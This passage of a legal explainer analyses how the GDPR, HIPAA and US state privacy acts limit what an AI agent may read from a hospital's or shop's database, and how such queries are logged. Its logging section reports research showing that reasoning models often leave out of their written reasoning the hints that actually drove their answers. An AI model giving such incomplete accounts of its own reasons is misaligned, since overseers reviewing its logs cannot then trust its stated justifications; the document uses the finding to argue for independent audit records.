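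Anthropic can argue that it does this as a processor. The EDPB permits a processor to offer a ready-made service if the customer approves its essential elements, and a hospital that accepts the 30 days has arguably made them part of its instructions. The monitoring also benefits customers by revealing stolen login details. But Anthropic chose the period, the data and the reviewers, and it aims largely to prevent harm to people outside the hospital. The hospital can refuse only by obtaining an exemption or using another model.

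Both readings are arguable while the contract lasts. The processor reading is weaker once the contract ends, because Anthropic's addendum allows it to keep data that are necessary to combat harmful use of its services, whereas Article 28 allows a processor to keep copies only if EU or national law requires it. A company that keeps patient data for its own reasons after its customer has asked for deletion is hard to describe as acting for that customer. As a controller, it could rely on legitimate interests under Article 6, but legitimate interests are not an exception under Article 9. A hospital should therefore choose an arrangement in which the provider keeps no patient data.

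**Product improvement** is too broad a term to classify. Anthropic's addendum includes debugging to repair errors that impair existing functions. Repairing a fault that degrades the billing agent's answers serves the hospital, but studying the hospital's prompts to decide what to sell next serves the provider, like the marketing company's use of its client's database. A contract that permits "improving our services" should split that permission into specific purposes, just as a hospital has to do with "billing".

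### What the business terms promise

Anthropic's business customers can have very different arrangements depending on the model they use and what they have negotiated.

| Arrangement | Where the prompts and answers go | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard access for software developers | Anthropic deletes them within 30 days | Enforcement of its usage policy, legal duties, services or agreements with other periods |
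| Covered Models | Anthropic or the cloud platform keeps them for at least 30 days, then deletes them | Safety investigations and legal duties extend the period |
| Zero data retention | Nobody stores them after the model has answered | Legal duties and misuse |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account | Anthropic is introducing the system in phases |

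Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the standard retention period, and its *API and data retention* defines zero retention. Zero retention requires approval, and even then Anthropic keeps the results of the automated classifiers that check prompts for misuse. Whether a result is personal data depends on what Anthropic records with it, but it probably is if it is linked to a clerk's account.

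These terms changed repeatedly in 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it overrode, for that model, its earlier promises of zero retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that health care providers, banks and law firms could not adopt the new models, and that Microsoft restricted their use internally. Willing attributes this partly to the GDPR. However, the GDPR sets no maximum retention period, and a customer can lawfully accept 30 days of retention if it can show that keeping the data that long is necessary and that it has a legal basis for doing so.

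In September Anthropic announced a different solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can store the monitoring data under their own encryption keys, and their own staff review anything the automated systems flag. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. For a hospital the solution is a real improvement, because it gives the hospital control over access and storage periods, two of the essential means. But the hospital also has another collection of patient data to protect and eventually delete. By late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still excluded zero retention by default for the latest model, Claude Fable 5.2, although eligible customers could get it temporarily for their internal applications.

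In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all agreed to act as processors for customers' content and not to train their general models on it without permission. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service could keep prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but approved customers could opt out. Google's cloud service cached prompts for up to 24 hours by default and could log some of them to detect abuse. Microsoft also accepted a controller's obligations when it used personal data for business operations such as billing and financial reporting. Willing reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring its most advanced models without retaining customers' prompts and answers.

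Willing also recommends asking what "zero retention" covers, since a provider may delete prompts but keep metadata and safety signals. Where the provider processes the data also matters, because a promise to delete them does not determine which country's authorities can demand them before deletion.

### Consumer agents and private messages

When someone uses an agent under a consumer account, by contrast, the provider sets its own purposes in its privacy policy and is generally a controller for them. According to an October 2025 version of Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company kept consumers' conversations for up to five years if they allowed their use for training. A clerk who pastes Moreno's row into a personal account sends it to a company that has no processor contract with the hospital, under settings that only the clerk controls. The EDPB expects employers to guard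 against such misuse through training and technical measures.

Like workplace assistants that search mailboxes, consumer agents affect people who never chose to use them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU authority for many global technology companies, warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that people who write to someone whose email or direct messages are connected to an agent are unlikely to know about the agent or what it may do with their data.

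Several companies had planned to train models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. The regulator says it has secured clear commitments that they will not. It considers such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and contrary to the GDPR. It has also obtained commitments from several companies not to train on special category data, though its discussions on that subject continue.

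This is the clearest recent sign of how a European regulator views training on data that an agent has fetched. The reasoning also fits Moreno, who did not choose the hospital's agent, just as someone who writes to a friend does not choose the friend's agent. But the statement names no companies, so outsiders cannot check who has promised what, and it reports commitments rather than a formal decision that a company could challenge in court. It is also expressly limited to training. The Data Protection Commission did not decide whether an agent may read a third party's messages to answer its user's question, and says it will continue to assess other issues with agents.

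### Rows without names

A hospital might try to avoid these difficulties by replacing patients' names with codes before any row leaves its systems. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. The rows remain personal data for the hospital because it can reverse the codes, but the provider may not be able to reverse them.

The CJEU considered this situation in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on its handling of the bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with names replaced by codes that only the Board could match to people. The EDPS found that the Board should have told people that Deloitte might receive their data. The EU's General Court annulled that finding, but the CJEU set aside that judgment.

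The CJEU held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. If a recipient has no reasonable means of identifying the people, the data may not be personal in its hands. But the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and must be judged from that organisation's point of view. The Board therefore had to tell people about the recipient, Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the regulation for EU institutions, whose definition of personal data is the same as the GDPR's.

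Codes would not help in the billing agent as described so far, because the clerk's question names Moreno and appears next to the coded row in the context window, so the provider could match the two. The hospital's software would have to replace her name in the question as well, and restore it only in the answer the clerk sees. It would also have to deal with her policy number, which her insurer can trace to her, and with doctors' notes, in which a rare illness or a relative's job may identify a patient without any name.

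If the hospital manages all this and the provider cannot identify anyone, the hospital's own duties would not change, and it would still have to tell patients about the provider. It would be unwise to do without a processor contract, even though one may no longer seem necessary because the data would not be personal in the provider's hands. A contractual ban on combining the rows with other customers' data helps make identification unlikely, and without it the hospital would find it harder to argue that the provider cannot tell whose invoice it has.

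## US law: HIPAA's minimum necessary standard and state privacy acts

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. If Ana Moreno's hospital is American, HIPAA governs the billing agent's queries, while a shop's agent is subject to any privacy acts its customers' states have passed. Congress enacted HIPAA mainly to improve health insurance and reduce administrative costs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, the act required the health department, HHS, to write privacy standards if lawmakers did not pass their own within a set time. HHS can amend the resulting regulation, the Privacy Rule, without a new act of Congress, as it did in November 2026.

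### A list of permitted uses

Under the GDPR, an organisation must consider why it collected data and whether a later use is compatible with that purpose. HIPAA instead lists the uses it permits without a patient's authorisation. According to Groom Law Group's *Reproductive Health Care New HIPAA Restrictions Compliance Checklist* (2024), these are treatment, payment, health care operations and the exceptions that the rules expressly name. Payment includes billing, managing claims and collecting debts. Health care operations include quality reviews, staff training, audits and business planning.

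Some questions are easier under HIPAA than under EU law. An EU hospital whose agent searches doctors' notes for evidence to appeal against an insurer's refusal has to argue that this new use is compatible with the original purpose of treatment. HIPAA counts such an appeal as part of payment, so a US hospital only has to consider how much of the notes the agent may read.

The difference is clearest in the search for donors, for which an EU hospital would very probably need its former patients' consent. Section 164.514(f) of the Privacy Rule lets a US hospital raise funds for itself without authorisation, using contact and demographic details, dates of care, the department, the treating doctor, the outcome of treatment and insurance status. The hospital must mention fundraising in its privacy notice and let people opt out. The agent may therefore select patients with private insurance and remove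 those who have died, since HHS counts a death as an outcome. But the fundraiser also wanted people who had paid large invoices promptly. Payment history is not on the list, so the hospital would have to drop that criterion or obtain authorisation.

A programmer can build a fixed tool from a list of permitted columns far more easily than from a compatibility test. However, "health care operations" is so broad that it covers many questions from hospital staff, and HIPAA then limits those queries mainly through the minimum necessary standard.

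### The minimum necessary standard

Section 164.502(b) requires covered entities and business associates to make "reasonable efforts" to limit protected health information to the minimum necessary for the intended purpose. The requirement applies when they use or disclose the information, or request it from another covered entity or business associate. "Reasonable efforts" is less strict than the GDPR's "limited to what is necessary", but section 164.514(d) sets out procedures that organisations have to work out for themselves under the GDPR.

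For internal uses, the hospital must identify which members of its workforce, or which classes of them, need access to do their jobs. It must also specify the categories of information they need and any conditions on access, and make reasonable efforts to enforce those limits. The hospital has to set these role-based limits before anyone runs a query, so the standard directly covers standing access, whereas under Article 5 of the GDPR it is debatable whether unused access counts as processing.

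Disclosures and requests to other organisations follow a different procedure. For routine ones, the hospital can write a standard protocol that limits the information to what is reasonably necessary. For all others, it must develop criteria and review each case individually. The billing agent sends rows to its model provider hundreds of times a day, so a protocol listing the permitted columns would suit those transfers. A lawyer's unexpected request for Moreno's billing history would need individual review. The rule doesn't explicitly require a person to do the review, and an agent could plausibly apply written criteria to simple cases. But the criteria are most likely to be incomplete for one-off requests, so a hospital would be wise to have an employee decide.

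The hospital may rely on a requester's view of what is necessary, if that is reasonable in the circumstances, when the requester is another covered entity, one of certain public officials, a professional who works for the hospital, or a researcher with the right documents. If an insurer asks for the doctor's note about a scan, the hospital may normally assume that the insurer needs it, because the standard binds the insurer too. It would be unreasonable to assume the same if the insurer asked for ten years of notes to settle one claim. An agent programmed to send whatever is requested doesn't check whether relying on the request is reasonable. The hospital also may not rely on the model's own plan as if it were such a request, so a line in the plan stating that all 80 columns are needed doesn't justify fetching them.

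Where the standard applies, the hospital may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified the whole record as reasonably necessary. Running `SELECT *` on the patient table comes close to requesting an entire record, and the programmer's convenience would be a poor justification for it.

The standard does not apply to:

- disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or requests by a provider for treatment;
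- uses or disclosures made to the patient;
- uses or disclosures that the patient has authorised;
- disclosures to HHS for enforcement;
- uses or disclosures required by law;
- uses or disclosures required to comply with HIPAA's own rules, such as the mandatory fields in an electronic claim.

### The billing clerk's agent

None of these exceptions covers the clerk's question about Moreno's invoice. The query is an internal use for payment, so HIPAA requires the hospital to have decided what billing clerks need to see. If it has chosen 12 of the 80 columns, the four-value query easily meets the minimum necessary standard.

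HIPAA defines the workforce as people working under the organisation's direct control, so the agent is not a member and has no role of its own that would show it needs access. The hospital should give the agent no more access than the clerks' role allows, and less where its tasks require less. The separate HIPAA Security Rule requires systems to admit only "persons or software programs" with access rights. A hospital can therefore register the agent as a program with its own login, but having a login doesn't mean the agent needs the data.

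The query that returns every column for 300 patients called Moreno fails the minimum necessary standard both because it retrieves 299 unrelated patients and because it takes nearly the entire record of each patient. The hospital could argue that it had made reasonable efforts if the clerk misspelled a name, the agent ran a looser search within the 12 columns, and the hospital corrected the fault once it noticed. A hospital that never restricted the columns couldn't make that argument.

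HIPAA permits an incidental use or disclosure, such as a clerk glimpsing another patient's name in a list of search results, only if the hospital had reasonable safeguards and had applied the minimum necessary standard where required. If an agent has unrestricted access, a glimpse that would have been permitted under well-restricted access can therefore be a violation.

HHS has pursued hospitals whose employees looked at records without a work-related reason. In 2023, Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State agreed to pay $240,000 after an investigation into 23 security guards who had used their logins to open patients' records. An unrestricted billing agent would let any employee who can use it obtain the same information, even without a login to the records system.

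### The clinician's agent

HIPAA's minimum necessary standard exempts "disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment", but not uses for treatment. Lawyers and vendors often leave out this limit and say that treatment is exempt. A doctor who reads a patient's record at their own hospital is using it, not disclosing it, because the information stays inside the organisation.

Suppose Moreno has an appointment about chest pain, and her doctor asks an agent to summarise her history. The agent reads her row, asks her family doctor's practice for recent test results, and sends everything to the model provider. Later, an emergency department in another city asks for her medication list, and the agent sends it.

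| Flow of data | What it is under HIPAA | Does the standard apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads Moreno's row for the hospital's doctor | Use for treatment | Yes |
| The agent asks the family practice for test results | Request by a provider for treatment | No |
| The agent sends her medication to the emergency department | Disclosure to a provider for treatment | No |
| The hospital's software sends her data to the model provider | Disclosure to a business associate | Yes, on the wording of the rule |

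In the first row of the table, the doctor's question to the agent is not an exempt "request by a health care provider for treatment", because section 164.502(b) is about requests to another covered entity or business associate, and the doctor is asking for the hospital's own data. HHS has also explained that the standard covers uses for treatment, though it accepts that a hospital's policies may give treating doctors the entire record if those policies say so explicitly and include a justification.

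In practice, the doctor's agent can read far more than the clerk's. A doctor investigating Moreno's chest pain may have good reason to look at her old operations, family illnesses and medication for another condition. But treating Moreno doesn't by itself justify giving the agent standing access to the full records of the other 499,999 patients, or having it read her religion and overdue invoices to prepare a medical summary.

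The last row is less certain, because one could argue that the treatment exemption should cover every step towards treating Moreno, including sending data to the model provider. The wording doesn't support this. The exemption depends on who receives the disclosure, and a company that runs a language model does not ordinarily provide health care. The hospital should therefore decide what the model needs separately from what the doctor may see. If the doctor only wants a chart of Moreno's blood pressure, the hospital's own software can draw it without sending anything to the model provider.

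### One service account for both

Many hospitals would prefer a single agent for all their staff. If that agent uses one service account, the account needs enough access for the staff who need the most, so the agent can read clinical notes even when a billing clerk asks the question. Instructing the model to treat clerks differently doesn't change the account's permissions.

Under the sensible reading of section 164.514(d), the agent takes on the role of the person it is serving. The hospital can do this with delegated access, or with separate service accounts for billing and treatment. It could also keep one account and have its software pass the user's role to the database with each query, if the database enforces the limits. HIPAA doesn't prescribe a technical method, but a hospital that uses a single account with no such controls will find it hard to show reasonable efforts to limit each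 class of employee to the information it needs.

Correctly enforced role permissions can still let an agent retrieve more data than HIPAA allows. Suppose Moreno's doctor asks the agent whether Moreno's insurance will cover a second scan. The doctor may read her full record for treatment, but this question is about payment, and the agent can probably answer it from the treatment code and the policy. Section 164.502(b) limits information by purpose as well as by role, so the hospital would need to restrict the query more than the doctor's permissions do.

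If the agent remembers what it learned while preparing Moreno's medical summary, it could later reveal her heart condition to a billing clerk, even though the clerk's query never touched the clinical columns. The hospital would have to restrict the agent's memory by role, as well as its database access. Tasks that run without a user also need an assigned role. An agent that checks all unpaid invoices overnight should have a billing clerk's permissions at most, even if the IT administrator who scheduled it can read the entire database.

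### When a model provider is a business associate

A company is a business associate if it creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information on a covered entity's behalf for a function that HIPAA regulates. A model provider that receives Moreno's row and explains her rejected invoice is therefore a business associate. If the hospital rents the agent from a software vendor and the vendor sends the row to the model provider, both companies are business associates, because the definition includes subcontractors. A company is not a business associate if it only sells the hospital a model to run on the hospital's own computers and never has access to patient information.

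The hospital needs a written contract before it sends any patient information. Under section 164.504(e), the contract must set out the permitted uses and disclosures, and require the business associate to:

- use and disclose the information only as the contract permits or the law requires;
- apply suitable safeguards and comply with the Security Rule for electronic records;
- report unauthorised uses and disclosures, including breaches;
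- bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions;
- help patients see and correct their records, and help account for certain disclosures;
- open its relevant practices and records to HHS;
- return or destroy the information when the contract ends, if feasible.

The hospital must also be able to end the contract if the business associate violates a material term. The minimum necessary standard applies directly to the business associate, and HHS expects the contract to be consistent with the hospital's own minimum necessary policies. A contract that lets the provider receive "all patient data" for a 12-column billing task would not meet that expectation.

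A HIPAA business associate contract closely resembles a GDPR processor contract, but it can give the provider more room to use data for its own needs. It may let the provider use information for its "proper management and administration" and to meet its legal responsibilities. A provider that keeps prompts for 30 days to detect abuse can reasonably argue that this is proper management, whereas under the GDPR the same retention may make it a controller. Training a general model for other customers is much harder to describe as administration, so the hospital's contract should prohibit it. The provider may de-identify patient information and use the result freely only if the contract allows the de-identification.

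HHS explained in its 2016 cloud computing guidance that a cloud company storing only encrypted health information is still a business associate, even if it has no key and cannot read the data. It reasoned that encryption protects confidentiality but does not by itself keep the information intact or available, for example after a server failure. There is a narrow exception for "conduits" such as internet carriers, which only transmit information and store it at most temporarily as part of the transmission. A model provider normally has to process readable text to produce an answer, so the case for treating it as a business associate is stronger. In 2016 Oregon Health & Science University paid $2.7 million to settle an investigation into issues that included storing more than 3,000 people's health information with a cloud company without a business associate contract.

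Large model providers sign these contracts, but not for every product, and a clerk's personal account has none. In 2025, OpenAI offered them to software developers case by case, and only for functions that could run without retaining prompts. Microsoft included a business associate agreement in its standard terms for eligible cloud customers, while Google required cloud customers to accept one and published a list of covered products. In January 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic launched products for health care organisations with support for HIPAA compliance. A hospital therefore has to check the particular model and feature as well as the company. An agreement that covers the model's answers may not cover web search or a connected tool, and a change in retention rules, like Anthropic's in June 2026, can affect which models a hospital can use.

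### The November 2026 amendments

HHS published its amendments to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. They take effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. HHS says the changes are meant to remove obstacles to coordinated care and to patients' access to their own information. Organisations generally have until 19 July 2027 to comply, according to Gayed (2026) in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*. HHS allows more time to amend qualifying business associate contracts, according to Pennic (2026) in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*.

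HHS's January 2021 proposal would have created an exception to the minimum necessary standard for care coordination and case management, such as arranging a patient's care among several providers (Fenwick, *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*). In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* still described the exception as only a possible part of the final rule. Neither Gayed's nor Pennic's summary lists it among the rule's main changes, but that omission is weak evidence that HHS dropped it. A hospital should check the amended section 164.502(b) before designing an agent that relies on the exception.

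The care coordination exception proposed in 2021 would not affect Moreno's rejected invoice, because investigating the invoice is a payment activity and the proposal concerned disclosures and requests involving health plans and providers, not a hospital's internal uses. The exception would matter more to an insurer's agent that collects records from several hospitals to coordinate one member's care. Without it, the insurer must limit each request to what that task requires.

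The final rule does contain a new permission, which Gayed reports lets hospitals and insurers disclose information without authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations and similar bodies to coordinate an individual's care. An agent could use this permission to tell a housing agency that a patient needs a ground-floor flat. The treatment exception would not ordinarily apply, because a housing agency is not a health care provider, and the new exception in the 2021 proposal did not cover such agencies either. The agent should therefore send the housing need without the patient's full medical history.

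The amendments also cover **personal health applications**, which are apps that serve patients rather than hospitals. Patients have a right to receive their electronic information through such an app if the hospital can readily produce it in that form, according to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026). The hospital must respond within 15 calendar days, half the previous limit, and can extend that deadline once by up to 30 days. Gayed reports that access through an app must be free.

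An AI agent could be such an app. If Moreno chooses one and asks the hospital to send it her whole record, the minimum necessary standard does not limit the disclosure, because she is exercising her own right of access. The app's developer works for her and is not the hospital's business associate, so HIPAA generally stops protecting the copy once the developer has it. If the hospital puts the same model into its own patient portal, the model's provider works for the hospital and needs a business associate contract. Health Data Management notes that one technology company can offer both kinds of product, so the hospital has to establish who the agent is acting for before it releases the data.

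The aims that GAO reports for HHS's amendments do not include regulating AI. HHS addressed AI more directly in January 2025, when it proposed revising the Security Rule. In the proposal, it stated that HIPAA protects electronic health information in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data held by regulated organisations, and that it expected those organisations to include AI tools in their risk analyses. Emmert (2026) reports in *HIPAA Update* that the revision was still a proposal in early 2026, and counts AI and vendor oversight among the emerging compliance problems. HHS's statement supports treating an agent's data as protected, but it doesn't set a limit on how many columns the agent may read. To decide that, a hospital has to apply a standard written for employees and paper requests.

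### California and Maryland: a retailer's agent

HIPAA does not apply to an ordinary shop, even if its database contains health information. State privacy acts protect some of this information. The California and Maryland acts exempt patient information that HIPAA already protects.

The California Consumer Privacy Act requires larger for-profit businesses to collect, use, retain and share personal information only in ways that are "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose they collected it for, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. Under state regulations, the purpose must match what consumers reasonably expect, which depends on their relationship with the business, the type of information and how clearly the business explained the purpose. To judge proportionality, the business considers the minimum information it needs, the possible harm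 to consumers and the safeguards it has in place. The business needs consent for any purpose that doesn't meet these requirements.

In 2025, California's attorney general applied the purpose rule in a $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline. The site had shared the titles of articles people read with advertisers, and some titles suggested that the reader had a serious illness. The case concerned advertising, but it shows that a general privacy notice may not justify a use that consumers would not expect.

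The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act took effect in October 2025 and applies to processing from April 2026. It limits collection of ordinary personal data to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer requested. Even with the consumer's consent, it prohibits collecting, processing or sharing sensitive data, including data on health, religious beliefs and ethnic origin, unless this is "strictly necessary" to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer requested.

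An agent's query usually reads data the business already holds. Maryland's limit on ordinary data applies to collection, so a later query mainly has to stay within the purposes the business disclosed or compatible ones. Its limit on sensitive data also covers processing, so it applies each time the agent reads that data.

Suppose the furniture shop with a "disability" column in its customer table sells in both states and falls under both acts.

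| What the agent does | California | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Reads an order number and dispatch date to tell a customer where a sofa is | Permitted | Permitted |
| Reads the disability column to arrange a suitable delivery | Permitted if the delivery requires it | Permitted only if strictly necessary for that delivery |
| Requests every column to explain a late payment | Very probably excessive | Prohibited for the disability column |
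| Searches the disability column for people likely to buy an adjustable chair | Probably needs consent | Prohibited unless the customer requested a service that strictly requires it |

The delivery example shows how much stricter Maryland's test can be than California's. The crew needs to know that a customer cannot use stairs, but not that the customer has multiple sclerosis, so a column containing only "step-free delivery" would serve the purpose with less data. Replacing the diagnosis would help show proportionality under California's test, while keeping the diagnosis available to the agent would be difficult to defend under Maryland's.

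If a business defined the requested service as broadly as "a personalised shopping experience" to avoid Maryland's restriction, "strictly necessary" would become almost meaningless. Such a definition also conflicts with the act's reference to a specific product or service. A customer who signs up for recommendations of furniture suited to a disability has requested that specific service, but buying a sofa is not a request for those recommendations.

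Maryland's definition of health data also depends on use, since it covers personal data that a business uses to identify a consumer's physical or mental health status. The CJEU's Lindenapotheke ruling focuses instead on what an order reveals about the customer. Under Maryland's wording, a record of an adjustable chair purchase is not necessarily health data while the shop uses it to arrange delivery, but it can become health data when a marketer asks the agent to infer from past purchases which customers are disabled. Blocking the disability column would not prevent this, so the shop would also have to restrict the questions its agent may answer from the purchase history.

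## Logging what agents query

A hospital that restricts what its billing agent may read must still be able to show, perhaps years later, what the agent read and why. This requires a query log that records who or what consulted which data, when, and for what task. The laws differ on whether a hospital must keep one, and none describes a log designed for agents.

### Where the duty to log comes from

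The GDPR does not expressly require an organisation to log each query. Article 30 requires a record of processing activities, such as billing, but that record need not include individual queries. The duty to log follows from accountability under Article 5(2) and from Article 32, which requires security appropriate to the risk. A hospital can hardly secure patient records if it cannot find out who opened them. The CNIL fined France Travail partly for inadequate logging. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) links logging to data minimisation and purpose limitation, because an organisation that cannot reconstruct where data travelled will struggle to justify its compliance with either principle.

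In *I v Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered a hospital's poor log of who had read patient files. A nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at the public hospital where she worked had read her file. The log showed only the last five consultations, and it identified the department rather than the person. The Finnish courts rejected her claim because she could not prove that anyone had looked without a good reason. The European Court found a violation of her right to private life because the hospital's poor records had left her unable to prove her claim.

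Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires police and other criminal justice authorities to log consultation and disclosure of personal data, among other operations. Logs of consultation and disclosure must make it possible to establish the justification, the date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted the data. This is the closest EU data protection law comes to specifying a query log, though the directive doesn't bind, for example, a hospital's billing office.

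In the United States, section 164.312(b) of HIPAA's Security Rule requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing or using electronic health information. Section 164.308 also requires regular review of audit logs and similar records. Neither provision lists the fields a log must have, but keeping a log that nobody reads does not satisfy the review requirement. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million to settle an investigation in which HHS found that someone had used a former employee's login to read patient records daily for a year without being detected.

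The EU AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 imposes a similar duty on organisations that use the system.

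None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. Steptoe confirms that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all three articles. The new start dates, given above the text of the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

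Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness but not explaining a rejected invoice, so an agent that judged which patients could be trusted with a payment plan might fall under the Act. Even then, the Act requires logs for purposes other than data minimisation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists these as helping to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its release, and monitor its operation. A log could do all of that without showing whether a query fetched more data than its task required. The Act prescribes detailed contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the reference database and the people who verified the result, as datenschutz notizen explains.

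### Why an ordinary database log is not enough

Most databases can record the queries they receive. An entry for the wide query about Ana Moreno might look like this:

`2026-04-14 10:32:07  svc_billing  SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = 'Moreno'`

This entry might be enough for a conventional billing program, because a programmer could look up which function runs that query and why. But the agent's model wrote this query, and `svc_billing` is the shared service account. The entry would therefore look the same whether a clerk had asked about an invoice, a fundraiser had asked about donors or the agent had been running an overnight check. It also omits which patients' rows the database returned, and rerunning the query a year later would not reliably recover them, because patients join, leave and change their names.

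The AEPD traces an agent's accesses to its design, its configuration (including standing instructions and scheduled jobs), and users' prompts. A useful log shows which of these led to each access. If every question about an invoice leads to a request for all 80 columns, the hospital needs to change the configuration, not reprimand a clerk.

The agent's software usually keeps its own record of the clerk's question and the model's steps. The simplest way to match this record to the database's log is to have the software number each task and attach that number to every query it sends. Delegated access would record the clerk's identity directly in the database's log, but not the task.

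### A log entry for the invoice question

Suppose the clerk asks about invoice 20718 and the agent runs the narrow query for four values. The hospital's software could write the following entry.

| Field | Entry | Legal question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task and query | Task 88213, query 1 of 1 | How often did the hospital consult data for this task? |
| Date and time | 14 April 2026, 10:32:07 | Was the processing lawful when it took place? |
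| Person and role | Clerk 417, billing office | Who made the request, and what could that role see? |
| Trigger | Typed request | Did a user, a schedule or the configuration cause the query? |
| Agent | Billing agent, version 12, `svc_billing` | Which model, instructions and permissions applied? |
| Purpose | Investigating rejected claims | Is this use compatible with the purpose of collection? |
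| Case | Invoice 20718 | What did the purpose require on this occasion? |
| Data read | Rejection code, insurer, policy number, policy expiry | Was each column necessary? |
| Patients | One, patient 30251 | Whose data did the hospital process? |
| Recipient | Model provider, same four columns | To whom did the hospital disclose the data? |
| Model's stated reason | "Find out why the insurer rejected the invoice" | None by itself |
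| Deletion date | 14 April 2029 | How long may the hospital keep this entry? |

The entry lists the columns but not their values. A reviewer can still judge minimisation, because the wide query would have produced an entry with 80 columns and 300 patients, which is obviously excessive. The entry omits the lawful basis because the hospital can look it up from the purpose. The patient field matters most when a query goes wrong, because without a list of the 300 patients the hospital could not tell whose records the agent had opened by mistake.

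The AEPD recommends protecting the integrity of such records. The agent should therefore be unable to edit its log, and the hospital's software should fill in every field except the model's stated reason.

### Whether the model's own reason is evidence

If the software required the model to state a purpose with every tool call, the log would contain a fluent justification even for unjustified queries.

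Such a sentence is good evidence that the model wrote those words before the query ran, but much weaker evidence of why it chose that query. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues slipped hints about the correct answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are now old, and the test did not involve database queries, but it shows that a plausible explanation can omit what determined the output. Asking the model for its reason months later is even less reliable, because it has no memory of the query and can only compose an explanation from whatever text the hospital shows it.

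Employees' reasons aren't always reliable either. UK police had to record a justification whenever they consulted personal data, until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed that requirement. The government argued that someone who looks up a record improperly is unlikely to enter an honest reason. An employee's written reason still carries more weight than a model's, because the employee can be questioned and disciplined.

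A purpose that the model invents is also open to legal objection, however sensible it sounds, because the hospital determines the purpose of the processing. The software should take the purpose from the hospital's list. It can do this reliably if the clerk opens the agent from the screen for invoice 20718, because the billing system then supplies both the task and the case number. If the clerk types a request into an empty box, either the clerk or a model has to classify it, and the log should record which of them did.

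The model's sentence is still worth keeping because a reviewer or an automatic check can compare it with the query's results. Either can flag the query for investigation if, for example, the sentence mentions one invoice but the query returned 300 patients' records.

### What a patient can find out from the log

The leading EU ruling on query logs is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Pankki S* (2023). J.M., an employee and customer of a Finnish bank, learned in 2014 that colleagues had consulted his customer data several times in late 2013. In May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had done so, when and why. The bank explained that someone with his surname owed money to a customer he advised, and that its internal auditors had wanted to rule out a conflict of interest. It refused to name the employees. The Finnish regulator supported the bank, reasoning that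 the log data were the employees' personal data and not J.M.'s.

The Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, entitles people to know the dates on which an organisation consulted their data and the purposes for which it did so. It reasoned that a log also shows how often and how intensively the organisation consulted the data, which helps the person check whether the stated purpose is true. A person can obtain the names of employees who acted on the organisation's instructions only if the names are essential for exercising the person's own rights, and the employees' rights must also be taken into account. Someone who only doubts the stated purpose, as J.M. did, can complain to the regulator, which can demand the information.

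J.M.'s bank already had the log, so the ruling does not expressly require anyone to create one. But the Court of Justice of the European Union counted log data among the measures by which a controller demonstrates compliance. Without a usable log, a hospital also could not tell Moreno when it had consulted her data or for what purpose, and a general description of the billing agent would not give her the dates. Together, these points are the best argument that the GDPR requires a hospital to account for its agent's individual queries.

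The ruling has three consequences for an agent:

- **Other patients can ask too.** If the agent ran the wide query, each of the other 299 patients called Moreno is entitled to learn that the hospital consulted their data on 14 April to explain somebody else's invoice. The hospital would have to say so without identifying Ana Moreno.
- **The model provider is a recipient.** The bank's employees were not recipients, because they belonged to the organisation. The provider is a separate company, and the GDPR's definition covers any body that receives the data, "whether a third party or not". The Court had already held that people can ask for specific recipients, so Moreno can learn the provider's name.
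- **The number of queries can mislead.** An agent may query Moreno's row six times to answer one question, which in a raw log looks like intense interest in her. Task numbers let the hospital explain that the six queries were one consultation.

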